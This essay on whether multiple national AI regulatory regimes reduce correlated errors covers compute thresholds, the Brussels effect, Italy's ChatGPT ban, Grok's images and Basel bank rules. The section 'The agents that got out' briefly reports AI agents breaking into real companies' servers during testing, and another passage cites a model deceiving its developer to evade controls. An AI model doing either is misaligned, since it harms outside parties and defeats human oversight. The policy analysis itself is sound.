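In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, in which case most of them will almost never fail at once. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

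Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided only about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Knight and Leveson suspect that programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. The common faults appeared among students at both universities, so bad habits picked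 up at one of them are an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification either, since researchers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

Supporters of the technique objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answer that a NASA-led group used a process close to the one their critics recommended and still found that failures were not independent. They also report that programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated.

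*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents' 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Using the majority answer from three programs still cut average failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Versions that share some errors are therefore useful if a vote combines their answers, but national AI regimes have no such vote.

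Lawmakers also face a problem that everyone finds hard, because they must judge how dangerous a model is before it has hurt anyone. They are much less isolated than the students, since they can read and copy each other's statutes. But governments want different things from AI rules, whereas the students all wanted the same program, and that should make governments' errors less alike. The analogy can't show whether this difference in goals outweighs the shared difficulty and the copying.

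Knight and Leveson also had a trusted program to check the others against, but there is no trusted AI law to use in the same way. If every regime adopts the same mistaken rule, people may take the agreement as evidence that the rule is right.

### One measure of danger in several laws

The main Western laws on frontier AI set which models need the most attention based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

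| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Passed in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 |

The American figure of 10^26 dates back at least to President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill, used the same number, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York then took its definition nearly verbatim from SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan,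 largely keeps the states' definition. Several American texts therefore use 10^26, but they may reflect little more than one decision to use it.

These rules do not all use the number in the same way. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but a developer can contest this by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate other models itself (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In its guidelines, the Commission describes training compute as an "imperfect proxy", according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. California's figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and so does New York's.

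Training compute was a reasonable guide when the largest training runs produced the most capable models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that this is no longer reliably true, because a model can gain ability after training. It can use more computing on each question by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. Developers can also connect it to tools and a memory, which turns a modest model into a capable agent. In one of Ansari's illustrations, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. That is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one.

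Counting reinforcement learning toward the thresholds, as the American laws do, may not help much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can take very little computing. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, falls below every threshold in the table. California and New York do not treat it as a frontier model, and in the EU the Commission would have to designate it.

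The threshold can also cover too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the figure would exempt some harmless models, but it would still miss small models that become dangerous by reasoning for longer.

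Most of the critics Ansari cites would keep the threshold as a first screen and add tests of what models can do. The gap matters less for the leading laboratories. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training any model above the threshold, so the largest companies remain covered even if some of their models fall below it. A newcomer that builds a capable model with little training is more likely to escape the rules, and it would escape them in California, New York and Illinois alike.

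New York's original RAISE Act would have differed from California's law by also covering models made by "distillation", in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. That would have included some capable models that took little computing to train. According to Cooley, the amended law removed this clause to match California, along with a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes simplified companies' duties but left regulators without two definitions to compare.

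### Company documents, evaluators and science

The same laws also rely on the companies' own accounts of how they manage risk. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the federal draft all require large developers to write and publish a safety framework. In Europe, the code of practice that developers can use to comply with the AI Act requires one too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the code is more specific than the American laws about who inside a company must own, monitor and check each risk. These more specific rules may expose some careless companies. But a company that doesn't know about a danger will probably leave it out of both the document it sends to Brussels and the one it publishes in California.

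A company can also satisfy the law with a framework that gives little detail. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory and general terms.

Regulators could correct for this by testing models themselves, but few people can do that work. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If governments turn to the same few outside organisations, a weakness in one organisation's tests could mislead all of those governments.

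Hiring more auditors would not necessarily make their errors independent. Illinois requires outside audits, but the audited company pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If they do, even auditors using different tests would lean towards the same error, a false permission. The federal draft would license auditors and let the government set rules on conflicts of interest, which could reduce the pressure to please customers.

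Lawmakers also share scientific sources. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 drew on a report by Governor Gavin Newsom's expert working group. When New York copied the law, it adopted those experts' reasoning too, whether or not its legislators had read the report. Shared science can make every regime less likely to be wrong, but a government can't easily get that benefit without also becoming more likely to make the same mistakes as the others.

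### Where the regimes really differ

AI law as a whole still varies widely. In 2024 Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and found 74 different requirements. Only three appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of a system's technical documentation. More than a third appeared in just one or two.

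China is the most important example for frontier models. Its security assessment and algorithm filing depend on a service's potential influence on the public, not on training compute. A reasoning model trained with too little compute to reach the American thresholds can therefore still face a government check in China. However, He Wei, a Beijing lawyer interviewed in *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), says Chinese regulators care about what AI generates and how companies label it. A check designed for politically sensitive text may not reveal that a model is good at breaking into computers.

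Britain leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators for fields such as data and competition, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia use licensing. But Mulrenan also reports that Peru and Vietnam have based laws on the EU's AI Act and that South Korea's has substantial similarities to it, so the laws in these three countries don't represent three fully independent judgements.

Some differences remain even among the American states. California gives employees of frontier developers special protection if they report dangers, but New York dropped this protection from its law. New York's regulator can write further rules, a power California's lacks. These differences could matter because an employee or an auditor might reveal a problem that a company's published framework had hidden.

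Different rules can still fail in the same case, as Knight and Leveson's programs did because of unrelated faults. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 began during testing. China's Interim Measures do not cover testing and, on one reading, neither does the EU's AI Act. However, according to an analysis Ansari cites, the Act has only narrow exceptions for systems that companies use internally.

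California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But its definition of a critical safety incident, which CounselStack reproduces, generally requires actual harm, such as death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls. An agent that enters another company's servers without hurting anyone might not count. The same kind of accident could fall outside the rules of all these governments, even though they had different reasons for setting those limits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft would not require actual harm, so it could close part of this gap if Congress passed it.

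### Do regulators follow one elite?

Robin Hanson thinks regulators tend to agree for social reasons. In *The World Forager Elite*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks why strict American rules on nuclear power would have held the technology back worldwide when dozens of other countries could have set different rules. He answers that elites everywhere talk to each other and reach a consensus, and regulators follow it because they will be blamed far more for a failure if they have deviated from it. He compares this to a band of foragers who settle a dispute by gossip, and then anyone who disagrees loses status.

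Hanson gives several other examples. The United States began with something like property rights in radio spectrum, then nationalised it, and nearly every other country copied what he considers the worse system. China went along with the consensus against human cloning, though many people had expected it not to. In early 2020, health authorities planned to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones until, in his account, elites decided otherwise and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. Countries also rejected alternatives such as deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and did not allow even small experiments.

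One objection is that regulators agree because they have found the best policy. A reader of the post raises it about aviation, where investigators study each crash and rules naturally move towards best practice. Hanson anticipates this objection and replies that many common policies aren't obviously right, and that regulators sometimes all change their minds at once without strong new evidence.

Hanson's examples vary in strength. He concedes that major powers may have pressed other countries on nuclear energy because it is close to weapons technology, and France built a large nuclear industry anyway. The pandemic is a weaker case than he suggests, because strong new evidence appeared when hospitals in northern Italy filled up. Sweden also avoided a general lockdown, and Britain began infecting volunteers in a trial in 2021. Spectrum is a better example, because so many countries copied the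 same choice when an alternative was available.

AI policy only partly fits his theory. China and the United States have not adopted the EU's approach, and Italy acted against ChatGPT when its neighbours did not. New York did match its rules to California's, but a wish to save companies the cost of following two sets of rules explains that at least as well as fear of blame does.

Regulators' motive for adopting the same rules matters less for hedging than it does to Hanson. A best practice is less likely to be wrong than a fashion, but a mistaken best practice is still wrong everywhere regulators have adopted it. Bank regulators had this problem with the Basel rules on capital. If Hanson's explanation is right, such an error would be harder to correct, because each regulator would wait for the others to move first.

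Today's regimes are probably independent enough to hedge against mistakes about privacy, content or hiring software, but much less so for catastrophic risks from frontier models. On those risks, the laws of California, New York and Illinois nearly amount to a single judgement. The EU is more independent because it sets a lower training-compute threshold and can designate models below it, but it still relies on training compute and the same kind of company document. China is the most separate of the major regimes, though much of its law addresses a different problem.

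Five similar laws don't amount to five separate safeguards, though a cross-border disaster has fewer separate chances to occur when regimes share a judgement. New York could make its law a better check on California's by restoring the distillation clause, but developers would then have one more definition to follow.

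## Do AI companies follow the strictest regime or the most lenient?

Trump argued for one national rulebook partly by warning that if companies operate under 50 sets of state laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that ...". R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* quotes this with approval and names California as the likely state. People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to predict instead that the most permissive regime will determine what happens to everyone.

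The value of having several regimes depends heavily on which prediction is right. In the earlier example of five regimes, if companies can always do what the most lenient regime allows, protection fails when any one regime is too lax, a 41% chance. If they follow the strictest regime everywhere, protection fails only when all five are too lax at once, a 0.001% chance. But companies would then also obey every needless prohibition, as if they needed every regime's approval.

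### Why the strictest rules might spread

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set standards for privacy, competition, health and the environment far beyond its borders, and that other states can do little about it. The EU doesn't have to force anyone abroad. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules in Europe, and they often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford lists the conditions for this in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). All five must hold:

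1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to stay out.
2. Its regulators have the capacity to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its politicians are willing to make the rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital can go elsewhere.
5. Companies can't divide their production between markets, or prefer not to, so they keep one standard even where the law would allow a laxer one.

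According to Bradford, the last condition largely explains when the effect occurs. Sometimes the law makes it impossible to treat markets separately, since two global companies can't merge everywhere except Europe. Sometimes the technology makes it impossible, or one version is cheaper to make than several. A company may also worry about telling some customers that it protects them less than it protects Europeans.

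AI fits the first three conditions fairly well, although the EU's evaluation unit is small. It fits the other two only partly. Users can't easily move, but a developer can train a model wherever it finds chips and electricity. Chatbots are also only partly divisible by country. A company can hide a feature or add a filter for users in one country at little cost, but training a second frontier model for them would be very expensive. A rule about the model itself is therefore more likely to spread to other countries, provided the company wants to sell in the country that made the rule.

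Bradford also describes a second step, in which foreign governments copy the EU's laws, partly because local companies that already comply with those laws lobby for them. If the EU's rule is wrong, a mistake that companies had been following for commercial reasons then becomes law in other countries. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the AI Act will become a global standard with the view that it is one approach among several. The Act leaves much regulatory diversity for others to learn from only if the second view is right.

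### Why companies might look for lenient rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under more lenient rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. A developer that finds one country's safety tests too burdensome could train its models in another. It could also leave the computers where they are and change which subsidiary is legally responsible for the service.

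The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put their models on the European market, so a company can't avoid it by moving its head office out of Europe. Foreign developers generally must also appoint a representative in the EU. Some scholars see these provisions as an attempt to remove opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that similar opportunities remain.

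### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold put both predictions into one model, a game between governments and companies. Within a single country it has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may not bother if the harm looks small, enforcement is expensive or the industry has captured it.
2. If it does regulate, each company chooses whether to comply or evade.
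3. If a company evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company that finds all this too costly can leave the market.

In an invented example, a company earns €100 million a year in a country. Following a new rule would cost it €30 million, and evading the rule carries a 50% chance of a €100 million fine. The company would keep €70 million by complying, an average of €50 million by evading and nothing by leaving, so it complies. If the chance of a fine drops to 20%, evading would leave it with an average of €80 million, so it evades. If instead the rule costs €120 million to follow and a €150 million fine for evading is certain, the company would lose money either way, so it leaves.

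Lancieri and colleagues write that when companies leave a country, it keeps its rules intact and protects its citizens, but may lose access to the latest technology. This is right for a chatbot that mishandles its users' data, but not for a model that someone abroad can use to attack the country's hospitals, because the attacker can still use the model after the company leaves.

Internationally, governments also compete for AI investment, and companies play them off against one another. The model then has four possible outcomes:

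| Outcome | What leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and companies can afford to comply country by country | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
| Harmonisation | The differences become so costly that governments agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Reviews of international mergers |
| Brussels effect | A powerful market regulates early and strictly, and separate versions cost too much | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
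| Full fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or give up markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

Lancieri and colleagues expect an outcome between the first and the last, in which governments go their own way on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefits them. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They worry most that companies will persuade governments everywhere to harmonise on lax rules. For anyone hoping to hedge against error, this would be the worst of the four outcomes, because the world would in practice have one rulebook, and its most likely mistake would be to allow something it should prohibit.

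The model is more useful for classifying outcomes than for predicting them, because it doesn't include the size of the costs. Estimating those costs requires looking at what companies have done.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's order against ChatGPT is a well-documented case of one country changing an AI company's practice. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, told people too little about this and didn't check users' ages.

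In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet the regulator's terms. OpenAI had to explain how it used data and let people object, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to correct or erase false statements about people, and ask Italian users to declare that they were adults. It had until September to introduce a proper system for verifying ages.

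When ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, some of OpenAI's changes applied much more widely than others. ThePrint reported that OpenAI would check ages at sign-up in Italy. OpenAI gave all European users a form for keeping their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. People outside Europe also received some of the new information about data use, according to a Garante statement reproduced in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

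The change that clearly applied worldwide is the hardest to credit to Italy. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI announced in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* that every user could now turn off chat history and keep new conversations out of training. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Dastin and Tong (2023), in *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*, that the feature came from months of work, not from the ban. A company has an obvious reason to deny that a regulator forced it to act, but Murati may have been right, since the ban was less than four weeks old.

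Even without the switch, one national regulator, Italy's Garante, changed what OpenAI did across Europe, partly because the same privacy law applies throughout the EU and France and Spain had opened their own inquiries. If the Garante had enforced a law that applied only in Italy, OpenAI would probably have made a separate version for that country.

### What the ban cost, and who got round it

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to estimate how much work Italians lost because of the ban. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure measures how often users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a finished release, which is rare. Broader measures of the same users' activity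 showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's wrong answers. *Beyond Code* (2025), however, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

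So the ban hurt programmers modestly, if at all. That is weak evidence of how much a ban would hurt them today, when AI writes far more code and does so much more accurately.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of Italians using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. Searches don't measure how many people got round the ban, but they weaken Bradford's fourth condition a little, because consumers who can't move to a more lenient country may still be able to use its services.

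OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, about a week before the ban. In February 2024 Ireland's data protection authority recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's European base, which made the authority OpenAI's lead privacy regulator for the whole EU. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million that November. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because jurisdiction had by then passed to Ireland, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law or why it had set up in Ireland.

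If this was arbitrage, it took only paperwork. Sources disagree about whether Ireland is more lenient. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies have captured its privacy regulator, and PPC Land quotes a campaign group's estimate that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it imposed on big companies. But those fines totalled about €2.8 billion by July 2024, more than any other European regulator had imposed.

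### Products that stay out of Europe

Other companies have responded to European rules by withholding products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from iPhones in the EU. Americans got the first of them that October, and Europeans got them the following spring. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, so the case is weak evidence of the AI Act's effects. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that could handle images as well as text, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

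Lancieri and colleagues cite delays like these as a reason to doubt that the AI Act will set a worldwide standard. The companies' explanations are not proof, since both had an interest in making European regulation look burdensome. But the delays show that a company can launch elsewhere first and enter Europe later. Rajan hopes that complying with European rules will make American products safer at home, but that depends on companies entering Europe before they have settled on a design.

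### Grok's images

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour at users' request, including some of children. Users could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. On 8 January 2026 xAI said it was limiting the image tools to paying subscribers. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed the same weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

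Other governments used their existing powers. Geopolitical Monitor (2026) lists an investigation by Britain's media regulator, a wider French inquiry, a demand for reports from India and a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general. The European Commission ordered X, the social network on which Grok runs, to preserve its internal documents. xAI answered that it would comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal".

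xAI proposed to follow each country's law in that country, which fits neither prediction. Lancieri and colleagues call this outcome multiple local regimes. A company can do this easily if its software can check where a user is. Trump's warning that the strictest state will rule is therefore less plausible for a chatbot's features than for cars, although it is harder to tell which American state a user is in than which country.

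Geopolitical Monitor considers the episode a failure of national regulation and warns of a world where the most permissive rules become the minimum standard everywhere. It has a point about the victims, because Indonesia can block Grok for Indonesians without a VPN but can't stop a man in another country from uploading an Indonesian woman's photograph. The article goes too far when it says that nobody stopped the images. Two governments had blocked the tool about two weeks after the flood of images began, and neither had to wait for other governments to agree.

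### The agents that got out

Grok was on sale, but the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, which makes them a harder case for a foreign regulator. The earliest responses, OpenAI's pause in some of its development and the White House accord, came from the companies and their own government.

The EU was slower. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarised. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

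Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release puts such incidents beyond its reach. But the exemption has limits:

- It does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data. The agents did end up on real companies' servers, but nobody had intended to test them there.
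- It would not cover a model that was already on sale when the test took place.
- It does not suspend other European laws, including those against breaking into computers.

The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. Once a company sells a model in Europe, the Commission could therefore argue that the duties to assess the model's risks and keep it secure applied before the sale too. That argument would be much weaker for a model the company never sold.

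If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a developer when its released model harms European customers, but it can only use ordinary criminal law if an unreleased model damages European servers. If the Commission is right, it can influence how a company runs tests in San Francisco when that company wants to sell in Europe.

### What market access can reach

These cases suggest that a strict regime's leverage over a company depends on whether the company needs that regime's market for what the rule covers. Italy could make OpenAI change its sign-up page because OpenAI wanted Italian users. Koonin's distinction between the use and the development of AI is similar, but a government can regulate some development by making compliance a condition of sale.

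The EU has tried to apply a copyright rule to training done elsewhere. According to the AI Act's preamble, any developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must have a copyright policy, wherever it trained the model. Since few developers would train a separate model just for Europe, such a rule could change the model that everyone gets. A Brussels effect on training is most likely to arise this way. But a developer can still sell the model elsewhere first, or choose not to sell it in Europe at all.

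If a company uses its most capable model only for its own research, the EU cannot influence it by threatening European sales of that model, because there are none. The EU could threaten the company's other products if the law allowed it, but even that might not be enough. If losing the European market cost a developer €5 billion and it expected to gain €50 billion by building a much stronger model before its rivals, it would accept the loss. Much of the danger that worries Scher and colleagues comes from this kind of internal research.

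A government has more leverage over developers on its own territory. California can require large developers to assess the risks of models they use internally because these developers have staff, offices and assets in the state. A government loses this leverage if the developers leave.

Writers who expect frontier training to move to lenient countries have so far offered more argument than evidence. Marwala warns that developers might relocate but names none that has. Lancieri and colleagues describe Trump's January 2025 order rescinding several of Biden's AI safety measures as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. They don't name a company that has done so. A new data centre abroad would not show that lenient rules attracted its owner, who might have gone there for cheap electricity or a subsidy.

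Developers have also had little reason to move. Most of the leading ones outside China are already in the United States, where no state law described here requires approval before training or release. A strict licensing law would test whether developers would leave, because it could cost a developer more than building its next data centre elsewhere. Legislators considering such a law have to guess how many would go. If they weaken the law for fear of losing developers, the lenient country will have set the standard even if no developer moves.

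## What happened when other dangerous technologies had one rule or many?

AI regimes are too new to show whether several are safer than one. Governments have regulated banks, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for much longer, sometimes under a common rule and sometimes under many different ones. We can compare these cases by asking whether the rule that failed was too lax or too strict, whether the regimes made their errors independently, whether the harm crossed borders, and whether anyone could correct the error afterwards.

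In banking, governments deliberately replaced different rules with a common one, and scholars still disagree about whether this helped spread the financial crisis that began in 2007.

### One capital rule for the world's banks

The common rule grew out of a fear that business would go to a more lenient country, which is also a concern with AI legislation. In 1983 the US Congress wanted American banks to have more capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. According to *Faulty Basel* (Levinson 2010), bankers objected that Japanese rivals would undercut them because regulators in Tokyo required so little capital.

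Congress therefore asked for an international standard. Britain and the United States agreed on one in 1986, and Japan soon joined them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in the Swiss city of Basel, adopted the first Basel Accord. The committee can't enforce the accord, and each country writes it into its own law. Banking regimes therefore remained national but became much less diverse.

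The accord set capital at 8% of a bank's assets, after adjusting each asset for its risk. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, works out what this meant once regulators also let banks rely on credit ratings:

| Asset worth $1,000 | Capital required | How much of it a bank could hold with $40 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | $80 | $500 |
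| Home mortgage | $40 | $1,000 |
| Mortgage-backed security with a good credit rating | $16 | $2,500 |
| US government bond | $0 | No limit |

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. Investors with the most senior claims get paid first, so rating agencies considered those claims very safe.

Romano thinks the low figure for mortgages was defensible in the 1980s, when banks lent mainly to people with good credit. Governments also wanted to protect mortgage lending. By the mid-2000s, lenders were making many subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit and worked only while house prices kept rising. Securities built from these loans got the same ratings as the older kind and needed the same $16 of capital. They paid more, so a bank that followed the rule exactly had a reason to prefer them despite the higher risk.

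Regulators didn't change the rule in time. Subprime borrowers had mostly repaid or refinanced between 1998 and 2006, which looked reassuring. Romano suspects that regulators also knew how hard an international agreement would be to revise. The committee had begun work on a second accord, Basel II, in 1998 and didn't approve it until 2004.

### Mortgages off the balance sheet

Banks could hold even less capital by using a conduit, a shell company that a bank sets up and guarantees but leaves off its balance sheet. The conduit buys long-term assets and pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually falls due within 30 days. It can repay the old paper as long as investors keep buying new paper.

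The low capital requirement depended on how the bank worded its guarantee (Acharya and Schnabl, *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?*, 2010). If a bank promised to repay investors whatever happened, regulators treated the conduit's assets as the bank's own. If it promised to repay only while those assets were performing, most regulators required no capital, though American regulators began to require a tenth of the normal amount in 2004. In practice the two promises were nearly the same, because the conduit's commercial paper almost always fell due before anyone declared the assets bad.

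Sachsen Landesbank, a regional bank in Germany, ran a conduit called Ormond Quay. In July 2007 it held about $11.4 billion of assets, mostly securities backed by residential and commercial mortgages, and more than a third of them came from the United States. The conduit's equity was about $36 million, so a loss of a third of 1% on its assets would have used it up.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could no longer value some of its funds. Investors stopped buying new commercial paper, and the extra interest they demanded on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points in a day. Banks then had to honour their guarantees. The first two to need a government rescue, the German banks Sachsen and IKB, had guaranteed more than three times their equity.

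### Did the common rule spread the crisis?

Romano argues that harmonisation turned an American problem into a worldwide one, because the Basel rules gave banks everywhere the same reason to own the same securities. American banks might have got into trouble with subprime mortgages even without them. In January 2007 conduits had $1.2 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding, and nearly half of their sponsors were financial institutions based outside the United States. Commercial banks had sponsored $714 billion of paper issued in dollars, and non-US banks accounted for $412 billion (58%) of that.

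When prices fell, the banks also reacted alike. Regulators had required or encouraged them to manage risk with similar statistical models, so they all sold at once, which pushed prices down further.

Romano compares banks with other investors to show that the rules mattered. On average, banks held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and concentrated more of their holdings in them. Investors outside the Basel rules apparently found these securities less attractive. But part of the difference arose because banks also made the securities and kept some while waiting to sell them.

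Spain provides better evidence. In the early 2000s its regulator, worried about a housing boom, required banks to hold the full 8% of capital against assets in conduits. Acharya and Schnabl found that no Spanish bank had conduits except Santander, which had some through a British subsidiary. Portugal seems to have followed Spain's rule, and no Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. Two countries are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if capital rules drove banks' behaviour.

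Spain's experience supports Romano's view that a different rule can be valuable, but it weakens her explanation of the error, because Spain applied the same accord as Germany and still required more of its banks. Basel allowed stricter rules, but most governments chose not to adopt them. Romano acknowledges that American regulators could have demanded more capital for subprime mortgages on their own, but politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. The United States had also adopted its own rule letting banks rely on credit ratings for mortgage securities before it moved to Basel II.

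Acharya and Schnabl blame weak regulation for the crisis. That is compatible with Romano's account, since a rule can be both common and too weak. But the emphasis matters when choosing between one rulebook and many, because harmonisation could have spread a good rule as effectively as it spread a bad one. If every country had copied Spain, banks would have had little reason to set up conduits.

Countries with different rules also had different problems. Canada began requiring capital against the usual guarantees in 2004, but exempted guarantees that paid out only in a general market disruption. Most Canadian conduits adopted that version. In 2007 some banks refused to pay, saying that the crisis did not qualify, and investors such as Canadian money market funds lost heavily. Spain avoided trouble with conduits, and Levinson praised it in 2010 for making banks build extra reserves during the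 boom. But two years later the Spanish government needed a euro-area rescue for banks that had lent too much against Spanish property.

It is still disputed how much smaller the crisis would have been without Basel. Banks often imitate one another without any rule, because a manager who fails along with everyone else gets less blame and governments are more likely to rescue many banks than one. Romano concedes this, but thinks Basel set the direction of that imitation. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, observe that the biggest banks had come to resemble one another in their markets and activities. Two of the most damaging failures, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were investment banks. In a lecture reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, Romano said only that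 "maybe" the crisis would have stayed in the United States without common incentives.

Her argument also doesn't apply to every shared rule. She writes that a simple limit on total borrowing would not steer banks towards any particular asset. The danger comes from rules that reward everyone for making the same choice. An AI law that exempts models trained with little computation might similarly encourage developers everywhere to find ways to give models dangerous abilities without much training computation.

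### The insurer with a savings-bank regulator

More diversity among regimes would not have solved the problem of AIG, an American insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets and business in 130 countries. Its financial products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a fee and covers the buyer's loss if a loan or security goes bad. The swaps worked much like insurance, but American law barred state insurance regulators from treating them as insurance and requiring sellers to hold capital against them.

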